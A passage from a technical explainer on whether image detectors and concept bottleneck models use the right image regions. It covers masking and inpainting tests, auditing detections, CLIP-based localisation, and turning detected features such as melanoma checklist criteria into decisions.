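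The groups should also cover the places where people will use the detector. In the Waterbirds dataset, the land backgrounds are all bamboo or broadleaf forest, according to *Just Train Twice*. Good recall on Waterbirds wouldn't show that a detector can find a duck's feet on a lawn.

Researchers with no particular cue in mind can group photographs by something already recorded, such as the site or the camera. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from 20 wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a Faster R-CNN on images from ten cameras and tested it on images from other days at the same sites and from nine new sites. At an IoU of 0.5, mAP was about 77% at the familiar sites and 71% at the new ones. The error rate of a classifier given the whole image rose from 19% at the familiar sites to 41% at the new ones.

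A gap like this reveals a weakness but doesn't identify its cause. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on images cropped to the animal, and its error still rose from 8% to 20% at new sites. Cropping had removed most of the background, so differences in lighting or viewpoint may also have mattered. *SatoyamaCT (2026)*, which presents a set of night-time wildlife images from Japan, still describes accuracy losses at unseen locations as a central challenge.

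Recall can be lower on land than near water even if the detector doesn't use water, because grass can hide part of a foot. Comparing only feet that annotators marked as fully visible removes that explanation. Comparing false detections also helps, because a detector that labels every foot near water "webbed" will have perfect recall there but will mislabel the crows' feet.

**Masking.** Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a feature's local region as the smallest part of the input needed to predict it. A model respects locality if its prediction depends only on that region. They measure this by replacing regions with a constant value, and note that boxes can supply the regions. In slightly simplified notation, the two measures for one feature in one image are

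R = |s(feature covered) − s(original)|

I = average of |s(other feature covered) − s(original)|

Here s is the model's score for the feature, and the average is over other features whose regions don't overlap with its own. R should be large and I close to 0. Raman and colleagues apply the measures to image-level models, many of which do poorly. For a detector, s can be the highest confidence of any "webbed foot" box that matches the annotated foot, or 0 if no box matches.

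For example, suppose a detector's score for the mallard's foot is 0.94. It falls to 0.03 when someone covers the foot and to 0.92 when someone covers the bill, so R = 0.91 and I = 0.02. Model C could produce these numbers, even though they look excellent, because the lake isn't on the list of features and nobody has covered it. The test therefore also needs to cover the surroundings. In principle, this can expose Model C even if nobody suspects the water, because it removes every outside cue at once.

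Covering everything outside the foot's box turns 99.5% of the photograph black, and networks can react badly to much less. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and gave the photographs to a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier. Its answers drifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", even when the squares covered unimportant parts first. With a quarter of the image black, its answers had little to do with the original content. So if a detection disappears after masking, it may have depended on the covered part, or the black area may have confused the network.

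The colour of the mask matters too. In Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), *The Elephant in the Room*, a YOLOv3 detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the box made no difference. When the researchers also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat", but random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". This is a single image, but it shows that background inside the box can affect the label and that a test with only one kind of mask can mislead.

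Several precautions help:

- Use more than one fill, such as black, the image's average colour and a blur.
- Cover an equally large patch elsewhere in the image as a control. If that lowers the score as much as covering the foot, the test has shown nothing about the foot.
- Use rectangles. A black patch cut to the outline of a webbed foot still has the shape of a webbed foot, and *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks (2022)* examines how such outlines give away the hidden object.
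- Cover the surroundings in steps, starting far from the foot, to see when the detection disappears.

Jain and colleagues also reduced the problem by training the ResNet on images with half the squares blacked out. Masked images then resemble the training data, but this produces a different network from the one under test. For a transformer classifier, they could leave out the pieces of the image they wanted to hide, and its predictions stayed much more stable. It would take a separate check to know whether this works as well for a transformer detector.

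Inpainting looks more natural because an image generator fills the covered region with plausible content. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, tested a YOLOv9 model that detects harbour seals in drone photographs. They replaced the seals with ice or water in 44 images, and all detections disappeared in 36 of them (82%). They report a mean confidence of 0.108 for the other eight, but this is well below the detector's threshold of 0.40, so it is probably the average over all 44 images. In that case, the remaining detections still scored about 0.6.

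Removing a whole seal, or a whole foot, can't show which detail the detector uses. A detector that marks every bird's foot as webbed would pass this test, because its box would disappear along with the foot. Replacing the webbed foot with an unwebbed one of the same size would be more informative. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues similarly replaced seals with boats. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a believable boat, and the detector still marked 10 of those as seals. Photographs of real boats would therefore be useful negative examples for training.

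*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts (2026)* reports that inpainting can leave faint patterns across the whole image, including outside the edited region. One program for recognising inpainted images was 94% accurate on ordinary examples, but 55% accurate after the researchers removed those wider patterns. Smoothing the edge of the edited region made little difference. A seal or foot detector may not react to these patterns, but a project team can check by inpainting an unimportant patch and seeing whether the detections change.

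Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also cut out the seals and pasted them onto 15 generated backgrounds, which gave 44 × 15 = 660 images. The detector lost the seals in only 42 of these (6.4%), but that average includes backgrounds such as offices and cities, where it lost almost none. It lost 14 of 44 on beaches and 8 of 44 on rocks, which are more realistic places for a seal, so the average may make the detector look more reliable than it is in practice. The researchers suggest that sand and rock sometimes obscured the seals, in which case the cause would be poor visibility rather than a missing cue.

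These experiments used only the 44 of 76 test images with a detection, so they left out any seals that the detector had missed in the other images. For the webbed-foot detector, it would be better to start from every annotated foot. If Model C misses a duck on a lawn but finds the same duck after someone moves it to a lake, that is strong evidence that the model uses the water.

Pasting creates unnatural edges, which can affect both training and testing. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, trained Faster R-CNN on household products pasted into indoor scenes and tested it on real kitchen photographs. With plain pasting, mAP was 65.9%. When they trained the detector on several copies of each scene, differing only in how the edges were blended, mAP rose to 73.7%, because the edges no longer helped the detector find the products. One blending method on its own lowered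 mAP to 58.4%, so smoother edges don't always help. Pasted edges could also affect a detector trained on Waterbirds, since every bird in that dataset is a cut-out.

The position of a pasted object can also affect detection. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a cut-out elephant around an image of a living room, and the detector found it in some places, missed it in others and once labelled it a chair. In a wider test on 29 images, pasted objects sometimes changed the detection of things they didn't touch. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes? (2025)* similarly reports that whether Grounding DINO, a text-prompted detector, found an inpainted robot on a street depended on the robot's position in the scene.

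One failed paste therefore proves little. A fair test puts each bird in several positions on several backgrounds, and includes a control in which a duck photographed on one lake is pasted onto another lake. Suppose a detector finds 95% of feet in the original photographs, 88% when the ducks are pasted onto another lake, and 52% when they are pasted onto a lawn. About 7 points of the loss then come from the editing, and the other 36 from the change of surroundings.

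### Auditing new images that have no boxes

Once a detector is in use, a person can audit it without annotated boxes by reviewing a random sample of its detections. The reviewer sees the whole photograph with the box drawn on it and an enlarged view of the box, then records one of a few answers, such as "webbed foot", "foot without webbing", "not a foot" or "can't tell". It is best to hide the confidence score, because a high number could sway the reviewer. Adding a few deliberately wrong boxes will show whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

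Checking by location works well for false detections because each box shows the reviewer where to look. To find missed feet, the reviewer has to search whole photographs in which the detector marked nothing, and most of those contain no feet.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 new photographs show one webbed foot each. The detector outputs 950 boxes, at most one per photograph. Of these, 900 are correct and 50 are false, so the detector has missed 100 feet. For simplicity, assume that all 100 are in the 9,050 photographs without a box.

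| | Reviewing 200 boxes | Reviewing 200 photographs without a box |
|---|---|---|
| Errors to expect | 200 × 50 / 950 ≈ 10 | 200 × 100 / 9,050 ≈ 2 |
| What the reviewer inspects | One marked place | The whole photograph |
| 95% range for the result | Precision of 91% to 97% | Recall of about 74% to 97% |

The second range comes from the Wilson interval for 2 errors in 200, which is 0.27% to 3.6%. Applied to 9,050 photographs, this gives between 25 and 323 missed feet. The same number of reviews therefore gives a useful estimate of precision but a very rough one of recall, and the recall reviews take longer.

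Lowering the confidence threshold makes the detector mark more places, which may include some of the feet it missed. However, the number of false boxes can grow quickly. Beery and colleagues report that their detectors had only 1% precision at 95% recall. At that precision, a reviewer would have to look at 95,000 boxes to find 950 feet. Some feet may not get a box at any usable threshold.

A better approach is to search where misses are likely. If the photographs have species labels, the reviewer can look at mallards without a "webbed foot" box. Some of these birds will be swimming with their feet under water, but the share of real misses should still be much higher than in the whole collection. Sampling a fixed number of photographs from each site also helps, because a random sample might include hardly any from a small site where the detector fails. A second detector can help find more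 places to look, but if it was trained on the same photographs, it may have learned the same shortcut and miss the same ducks on land.

A reviewer also can't always judge whether a mark is correct. Taib and colleagues ignored marks outside the known tumours in breasts with cancer, because those marks might have been undiscovered cancers. They cite a Swedish study in which the same program flagged 19 patients whom two human readers had dismissed, and biopsies confirmed cancer in all of them. A webbed foot is much easier to recognise than an early tumour, but reviewers should still be able to answer "can't tell" when the foot is only a few pixels wide.

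## Do models trained without locations use the right part of the image?

A model trained only with image-level labels can predict "webbed foot" from any part of the photograph that helps. Most of the evidence on which parts such models use comes from concept bottleneck models (CBMs). In bird photographs, CBMs often predict a feature such as tail colour from the rest of the bird. They use the right part more often when the labels are accurate for each image and the features appear in many different combinations.

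### Heatmaps of bird features

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained CBMs on two datasets. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues had assigned by species. The other dataset contains 36,369 knee X-rays, labelled image by image for ten signs of arthritis.

There are three ways to train the two parts of a CBM, the feature predictor and the class predictor:

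| Variant | Feature predictor | Class predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Learns from the feature labels | Learns from the true feature labels |
| Sequential | Learns from the feature labels | Learns afterwards, from the feature predictor's scores |
| Joint | Learns from the feature labels and the class labels | Learns at the same time, from the current scores |

Joint training minimises the class error plus λ times the feature error, with λ = 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the knees. Because the feature predictor is also adjusted to reduce the class error, the feature scores can carry extra information about the class, a problem called information leakage.

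To see which pixels affected the predictions, the researchers made saliency maps with three methods. The main one, Integrated Gradients, gradually turns an uninformative image, such as random noise, into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. For "wing pattern", the map covered the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. Both models had predicted these features correctly, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem.

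All the heatmaps in the paper show birds, so we can't use them to judge whether the knee models, which had labels for each image, did better. There are also only a handful of heatmaps, with no count of how often they missed the right part of the image.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) trained four CBMs on CUB (one independent, one sequential and two joint). They examined the models mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a score among the units of each earlier layer in turn until every pixel has a share. The relevance generally spread over the whole bird, and the eye stood out most often. In a photograph of a wren, the relevance maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked much the same.

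CUB marks each body part with a point instead of a box, so the error was measured as the distance from that point to the most relevant pixel on the map. For the independent model, this distance averaged around 100 pixels in photographs 299 pixels wide and high. The maps were hardly better than always picking the centre of the photograph, which would miss a randomly placed part by about 114 pixels on average.

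Assigning labels by species could explain these results. In CUB, male and female mallards have the same attribute labels, although they look different. A model that recognises a mallard by its head can therefore match every label, including the colour of a leg hidden in the grass.

### Why covering a part is stronger evidence

A saliency map is an estimate, and it can misrepresent the model. Suppose a model calculates its score for "webbed foot" as

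s = 0.9 × min(1, 2f) + 0.1 × w

where f and w range from 0 to 1 and measure how much foot and how much water is visible. In a photograph with f = w = 1, the score is 1, and the foot contributes 0.9 of that. But a slightly less visible foot would contribute just as much, because 2f would still be above 1, whereas slightly less water would lower the score. A map based on small changes to the photograph would therefore highlight the lake and ignore the foot. Covering each in turn gives the right answer: without the foot the score drops to 0.1, and without the lake only to 0.9.

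Integrated Gradients avoids this error because it starts from an uninformative image. However, when Furby and colleagues applied several methods to the same CBM, the most relevant pixel under Integrated Gradients was about a third further from the labelled part than under LRP or plain gradients. The measured distance therefore depends on the method as well as the model. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs.

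Covering a part and measuring how the output changes doesn't require an estimate of relevance. The test still needs controls, because a black patch can change a network's output wherever it is placed. If the score barely changes, this shows only that the model didn't need the part in that photograph. It may still use the part when other cues are missing.

### Three measures of locality

Masking is one of three measures of locality that Raman and colleagues use.

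| Measure | What changes | Result if the model respects locality |
|---|---|---|
| Locality leakage | A program searches for the change outside the feature's region that moves its score most | Close to 0 |
| Locality intervention | Another image from the dataset, with the same true value for the feature, replaces the original; the measure uses the one whose score differs most | Close to 0 |
| Locality masking | A mask covers the feature's own region, then the regions of unrelated features | Large for its own region, close to 0 for the others |

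All three measures are averages over features. Locality leakage concerns which pixels a score comes from, so it differs from information leakage, which concerns what the score reveals about the class. The intervention measure doesn't need boxes, but it also rises when the model is wrong about one of the two images.

To measure locality leakage, the researchers created simple images with one, two, four or eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. They chose each shape independently, so the models couldn't learn to predict one from another. The CBMs identified every shape correctly, but changing only the pixels outside a shape's position could still move its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in models with seven layers. Deeper models were more affected by these changes, even when the researchers held constant either the number of weights or the area of the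 image that could influence each output.

The researchers tried penalizing large weights and adding deliberately disturbed images to the training data (adversarial training). Neither brought leakage below about 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

The search can produce images that no camera would, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. On ordinary images with eight shapes, the intervention measure was only 0.06 for models trained on half of the available feature combinations. The models probably used the right shape most of the time, but an unnatural pattern elsewhere in the image could override it.

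The order in which a network's layers train may also matter. Wang and Farrahi (2023), in *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification*, compared classifiers that trained all layers at once with classifiers that trained them one after another. They measured how well each classifier's saliency maps overlapped annotated boxes on 987 chest X-rays and 2,000 everyday photographs. Training layer by layer gave the higher IoU for 86% of the X-rays and 74% of the photographs. The classifiers were not CBMs, and the evidence again depends on saliency maps.

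### Covering parts of birds and everyday objects

The masking results on real photographs give more reason for concern. Raman and colleagues used CUB and a version of COCO with ten everyday objects as features. For COCO, they blacked out the annotated boxes. For CUB, which has only points, they blacked out everything within 30% of the image width of a part's point, except pixels closer to another part. The table shows the average change in a feature's score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

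| Model | CUB: own part covered | CUB: unrelated part covered | COCO: own object covered | COCO: unrelated object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The label-free CBM gets its features from a language model instead of human labels. CEM represents each feature as a list of numbers instead of a single score, and ProbCBM adds an estimate of uncertainty.

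On CUB, predictions changed by almost the same amount whichever part the mask covered. For example, covering the belly changed the standard CBM's predictions about the back by about 0.10, roughly as much as its predictions about the belly. Filling the mask with average colours instead of black gave similar results. The changes are probably small partly because CUB lists every colour and shape as a separate attribute. Most of these are absent from any one bird, so their scores are already low and have little room to fall.

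Tail colour is the clearest example. Even the largest masks over the tail left confident predictions about its colour largely unchanged. CUB's labels give the tail's colour even in photographs where something hides the tail, so training rewards models for predicting the colour without seeing the tail.

The standard CBM did better on COCO, where covering the right object had about one and a half times the effect of covering a different one. This may be because COCO's labels describe what is in each image, and a bowl is less strongly associated with a spoon than a mallard's tail is with its head.

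The results on CUB give little support for Raman and colleagues' suggestion to use CEM or ProbCBM where possible, which they based partly on the two models' lower leakage on the simple shapes. Both models' scores hardly changed when a mask covered an unrelated part, or even when it covered the right part.

### Accurate labels and varied combinations

If two features always appear together, a model trained with image-level labels can't learn which pixels belong to which. Raman and colleagues tested this by training models on between 25% and 100% of the feature combinations in each dataset. The intervention measure fell as the share of combinations increased, and at 50% it was 0.14 for both CUB and COCO.

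They also derive a bound on how well a model could predict a feature without using it at all. Suppose the model already knows some other features perfectly, and s of them provide cues to webbed feet. Each cue is present in at least a share β of the images and, when present, gives the wrong answer at most a share α of the time. The error ε for "webbed foot" can then be as low as

ε ≤ α + (1 − β)^s.

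With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 5, this gives 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so a model could get "webbed foot" right 92% of the time without using any pixels of a foot. The second term, the chance that no cue is present, is correct only if the cues occur independently. In practice, a flat bill and a duck-shaped body tend to appear together, so the real error could be higher. Photographs of thin-billed terns would make the bill a less reliable cue.

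Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the earlier results came from CUB's labels, not from CBMs as such. They generated pictures of three playing cards. The features were the cards in view, such as "Four of Clubs", and the class was the rank of the hand in Three Card Poker. They made three versions of the dataset, with 10,000 images each:

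- **Random hands.** A program picked each hand at random from all 52 cards.
- **Poker hands.** The program balanced the ranks, so some cards appeared together more often than others.
- **Fixed hands.** Each rank had a single hand, using only 11 cards in total. As in CUB, the class determined every feature label.

They then used LRP to measure how much of the positive relevance on the three cards lay on the correct one. For random and poker hands, the share was between 70% and 80% for most cards. A network trained without card labels reached only 30% to 40%, about what an even split would give.

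With fixed hands, the share was low for most cards, except the Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades. Each of these appears in two hands, so the model had a chance to learn which card was which. The Two and the Four of Hearts appear only in the same hand, so the labels give no way to tell them apart.

For the random hands, the accuracy is also good evidence that the models use the right part of the image. The other two cards give almost no clue to whether the Four of Clubs is present, so a model has to use that card to label it accurately. The CBMs got 99.9% of the card labels right, whereas always answering "absent" would get 94% right.

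Results on real images were mixed. The same researchers trained CBMs on CheXpert, which has over 224,000 chest X-rays, using 13 findings such as "fracture" as features. Software had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, so some were wrong, and the CBMs got only 75% of the findings right. For comparison, the researchers made class-level versions of the dataset by keeping only images with the most common combination of three, four or five findings.

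Models trained on the class-level versions used much the same area for every finding, while models trained with labels for each image produced a distinct map for each. But less than 40% of the relevance fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. Labels for each image improved results for some findings, including collapsed lung tissue, and worsened them for others, including lung opacity. The class-level versions were also much smaller (636 to 44,974 images), which may explain some of the difference.

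Furby and colleagues conclude that accurate labels and varied combinations of features matter most, and that labeling each image makes both easier to achieve. These labels are not enough, though, if every webbed foot in the collection appears beside a lake.

### The case for image-level labels

The main advantage of image-level labels is that they take less work, especially when people assign them by class. Describing 200 species with 112 attributes takes 22,400 decisions. Labelling each CUB photograph separately would take about 1.3 million, and drawing boxes is slower still. This is a strong argument for image-level labels if someone needs many features and cares mainly about the species.

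Context can also make predictions more accurate. A swimming mallard's feet are under water, but a model that recognises the bird can still predict that they are webbed. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much context contributes by reducing its influence on the feature scores. Classification accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points on CUB, 0.33 on photographs of monuments and 0.75 on ImageNet. Context therefore helped slightly, although their method removes only part of its influence.

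Some features also can't be tied to a region smaller than the whole bird or chest. CUB's attributes include a bird's primary colour, and a heart on a chest X-ray is enlarged relative to the chest around it. A box around the whole bird or chest would add little to an image-level label.

Raman and colleagues agree about such features, whose relevant region is the entire image. Every model then respects locality by definition, so the measures cannot detect a violation. But they reject the argument that using context is an advantage. Although a cue from outside the relevant region may give accurate predictions, the score then no longer shows that the feature itself is present, and a change elsewhere in the image can distort the score.

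If a model recognises the swimming mallard's species from its head and then outputs "webbed foot", the foot is not additional evidence for the species. The output is true of the bird, and it does no harm if the user only wants the species. But someone who reads the list of features to check the classification would count the evidence from the head twice.

### Getting locations without drawing boxes

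Several methods from 2025 try to tie each feature to a place in the image with no more labeling effort than image-level labels require. The three described here use CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and phrases into lists of numbers. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures to make the two lists similar when the image and text match. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "webbed foot" can therefore replace a human label for that feature.

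CLIP similarity is a poor guide to whether a feature is visible. On CUB, Kazmierczak and colleagues found an average CLIP score of 15.58 for photographs of a class with the feature visible, 15.61 for photographs of the same class without it, and 12.73 for photographs of a class that never has it. The scores depended more on the class than on whether the feature was visible. In half of the comparisons within a class, the group without the feature scored higher. On ImageNet and the monuments, this happened in 40% of comparisons. The researchers note that the photographs without the feature were more often close-ups, which may have raised their scores.

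*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) introduces **SALF-CBM**, which gets locations from CLIP by drawing on the photograph. A program draws a red circle at each position in a 7 × 7 grid, one at a time, and CLIP compares each marked photograph with each feature's phrase. The circle makes CLIP's output depend more on what is inside it, so the results form a coarse map for each feature. A new layer on top of an existing network then learns to reproduce these maps, and a final layer predicts the class from the average of each map.

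They tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The maps' mean IoU was 0.583, compared with 0.558 for FullGrad, the best saliency method they tested, and 0.533 for Grad-CAM. FullGrad had a higher mean average precision, 88.4% against 85.3%. The features in this test were whole classes, such as "An image of a goose", so the result doesn't show how well the method finds parts.

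Small parts would probably be difficult. At CLIP's usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, a foot that measures 60 × 50 pixels in a 1,000 × 600 photograph shrinks to about 13 × 19 pixels. The circle is 64 pixels across, so it would also include some of the leg, belly and lake.

The maps do let a user correct the model in a single part of the image. In one example, the model misclassified a traffic light as a parking meter. The researchers raised the scores for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" around the lights, and the predicted class changed to "traffic light".

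*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* divides the photograph into patches and uses CLIP to select the phrases that best fit each patch. For every feature, the model learns a prototype, a list of numbers that represents the feature's typical appearance. Comparing the prototype with each patch gives a map of where the feature probably is. An extra term in the loss penalises the model if the patches that influence a feature's score differ from the patches where the map places the feature.

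The researchers compared it with a label-free CBM and with VLG-CBM, whose training uses boxes from a text-prompted detector. They annotated parts in a sample of images and checked whether each model's Grad-CAM map covered the correct part. They also blacked out the part's box and measured how much of the feature's score remained.

| Dataset and measure | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware CBM |
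|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: map includes the part's point | 65% | 54% | 72% |
| Birds: mean IoU with the part's box | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Birds: score left after covering the part | 87% | 90% | 79% |
| Cars: map includes the part's point | 38% | 21% | 72% |
| Cars: mean IoU with the part's box | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Skin disease: map includes the lesion's point | 87% | 65% | 85% |
| Skin disease: mean IoU with the lesion's box | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
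| Skin disease: score left after covering the lesion | 81% | 89% | 66% |

The improvement is large for cars but modest for birds. The bird maps covered 51% of the part's box, up from 38% for the label-free CBM, but the IoU hardly rose. The highlighted areas were therefore probably larger, which makes them more likely to include the right point. The masking result is the most informative because it doesn't depend on Grad-CAM. Even in the locality-aware model, a bird feature kept 79% of its score after the part was masked, so the model still relied heavily on the rest of the image.

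VLG-CBM did worst on all these measures, although its training used a detector's boxes. This is only weak evidence about the detector, because the test measured which pixels the finished CBM used and did not score the boxes. It suggests that boxes can improve a CBM's training labels without making the CBM use the pixels inside them.

**CHILI.** Kazmierczak and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and split its score into parts. CLIP's image network is a transformer, and each of its layers contains several attention heads, which collect information from different patches. The score is approximately a sum of contributions, one for each combination of layer, head and patch. CHILI first filters out patches with isolated extreme values, which don't correspond to anything at that location. It then gives each head a weight according to how well its contributions overlap with the feature:

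w = average of (1 − e^(−α × IoU))

Here the IoU compares the head's most active patches with a mask of the feature, and α controls how quickly the weight rises. A head whose most active patches don't overlap with the mask has a weight of 0. CHILI adds up the weighted contributions and treats the rest as context.

CHILI improved CLIP's ability to distinguish images with a feature from images of the same class without it. The researchers measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the feature scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC rose from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB and from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, which is still weak. Mean IoU for locating parts of ImageNet objects rose from 0.462 to 0.477.

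CHILI needs no further training, but it does need locations. The researchers calculated the weights using the mask of one feature in every training image. Anyone with such masks could also turn them into boxes and train a detector, but Kazmierczak and colleagues compare CHILI only with other ways of reading locations from a trained network.

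## How are detected features turned into a decision about the image?

A detector might output a dozen boxes for one photograph and none for the next, but most classifiers need the same number of inputs every time. The designer therefore has to choose how to summarise the boxes as a fixed set of values, and any summary loses information.

### From boxes to a fixed list of inputs

Suppose a detector outputs three boxes for a photograph of a mallard, 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high:

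| Feature | Corners | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Webbed foot | (212, 340) to (268, 391) | 0.94 |
| Webbed foot | (250, 345) to (310, 395) | 0.72 |
| Flat bill | (430, 130) to (480, 155) | 0.88 |

A program can summarise the "webbed foot" boxes in several ways:

| Input | Value here | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: is there a box with a confidence of at least 0.5? | 1 (yes) | Number, size, position and confidence |
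| Highest confidence | 0.94 | The second foot, and the size and position of both |
| Count | 2 | Confidence, size and position |
| Area: the share of the image that the boxes cover | 0.84% | Whether there is one large foot or several small ones |
| Spatial relation: is the best bill box above the best foot box? | 1 (yes) | The distance between them, and all other boxes |

The area counts the overlap between the two feet only once: (2,856 + 3,000 − 828) / 600,000 ≈ 0.84%.

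The presence of a feature is enough to decide whether the bird is a waterbird. Counts are needed to tell how many birds are in the picture, and area is needed if a doctor wants to know how much of a skin lesion a pattern covers. Comparing the positions of a foot and a bill can check whether they could belong to the same bird, but both detections must be correct, and a rule that expects the bill above the feet may fail when a duck is preening.

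Using all five inputs isn't always better. The area of a foot in the image also depends on how far away the photographer stood. If people photographed waterbirds from further away than landbirds, a classifier could use small boxes as a sign of a waterbird.

A presence value of 0 is ambiguous because the feature may be absent or just hidden, as when a swimming duck's webbed feet are under water. If the detector is also trained on "foot without webbing", the program can record "unknown" instead of "absent" when it finds neither kind of foot.

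Researchers used detector outputs as classifier inputs well before current detectors existed. *Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2010) ran a large collection of object detectors over a photograph, kept each detector's strongest response in different parts of the image, and gave these numbers to a linear classifier that recognised the scene. *Part-based R-CNNs for Fine-grained Category Detection* (Zhang, Donahue and colleagues, 2014) located a bird's head and body, described each region with a network's internal activity, and predicted the species from these descriptions. A person could check where the head was, but not which of its features had suggested the species, because the numbers describing each region had no names.

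### The seven-point checklist for melanoma

Dermatologists use a checklist of seven visible features to decide whether a skin lesion might be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* gives the points for each feature, and *Cancer Diagnosis Using Deep Learning* describes what they look like:

| Criterion | Appearance | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | A net of lines with uneven colour and thickness | 2 |
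| Blue-white veil | A blue patch with a white haze and no clear structure | 2 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | Irregular blood vessels, seen as dots or lines | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | Lines that radiate from the edge of the lesion | 1 |
| Irregular dots or globules | Spots that vary in shape, colour and spacing | 1 |
| Irregular pigmentation | Blotches without a regular shape or distribution | 1 |
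| Regression structures | White, scar-like areas that have lost pigment | 1 |

The first three criteria are major and the other four are minor. A total of 3 or more is suspicious. Each criterion counts once, however many boxes it has, so the checklist uses only whether it is present.

Suppose a lesion has a blue-white veil, which scores 2 points, and irregular streaks, a minor criterion that scores 1. The correct total is 3, which is suspicious. If the detector finds the veil but misses the streaks, the total is 2 and the lesion is classified as harmless.

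A doctor who sees only "not suspicious" has no reason to question it. If the program also shows the boxes and the total, she can see that the detector found only a veil and that one more criterion would change the result. Streaks occur at the edge of a lesion, so she looks there and finds streaks that the detector missed. She marks them, which raises the total to 3, and the program now reports the lesion as suspicious.

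The boxes also help when the total is too high. If the detector has labeled a hair as "streaks", the doctor can delete that box. Two errors can cancel out, for example if the detector misses the streaks but marks a speck of dirt as an irregular dot. The total is then correct, and the doctor can find the errors only by checking the boxes.

Each major criterion adds 2 points and each minor criterion adds 1, so every lesion with exactly 3 points has at least one minor criterion. If the detector misses one minor criterion in such a lesion, the total falls to 2. A clinic could therefore ask a doctor to review every lesion with 2 points. It would also have to review some lesions with 1 point, because missing a major criterion lowers the total from 3 to 1.

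Existing detectors don't supply all of these inputs. The YOLOv8 skin models described earlier find pigment networks, globules and streaks, but don't classify them as atypical or irregular. A project would need to annotate "irregular streaks" as a separate feature, and experts may disagree more about whether streaks are irregular than about whether they are present.

Even if a detector identified every feature exactly as doctors do, the checklist would still miss some melanomas. In *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms*, a revised version of the checklist identified 98% of melanomas larger than 5 mm but only 60% of smaller ones. The same paper cites an earlier study in which 22 of 24 melanomas under 5 mm had 3 points or more, so the result depends on the patients or on how doctors apply the criteria.

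Another checklist with the same name and scoring doesn't suit a detector, because some of its criteria aren't visible in a single photograph. *Melanoma Skin Cancer* lists the criteria, which include itching and a change in size.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a rule for "mallard" requires a webbed foot, a flat bill and orange legs. If the detector finds each of these 90% of the time, and misses are independent, it finds all three with a probability of

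0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

The rule therefore misses more than a quarter of mallards, although each feature has a recall of 90%. Longer rules do worse:

| Features required | Each found 90% of the time | Each found 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 73% | 91% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 7 | 48% | 81% |

In practice, misses aren't independent, because a blurred photograph can hide all the features at once. The detector would find all three features in 90% of photographs if the misses always coincided, and in 70% if they never did. Independent misses would give a figure close to the bottom of that range, so correlated misses usually help a rule that requires all three features.

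Accepting any two of the three features makes the rule much more tolerant:

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972.

But the tolerant rule also wrongly accepts more photographs of other birds. If the detector wrongly reports each feature in 10% of those photographs, and these errors are independent, the strict rule accepts 0.1% of them and the tolerant rule accepts 2.8%. The better choice depends on how common mallards are and whether missing a mallard does more harm than accepting another bird.

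The checklist falls between these two rules. A lesion with only a veil and streaks needs both detections to reach 3 points, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If it also has irregular dots, detecting the veil and at least one of the two minor criteria is enough, and the probability rises to 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) ≈ 89%. These figures leave out false detections, which could push either lesion over the threshold by mistake.

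### Linear scores, trees and logical rules

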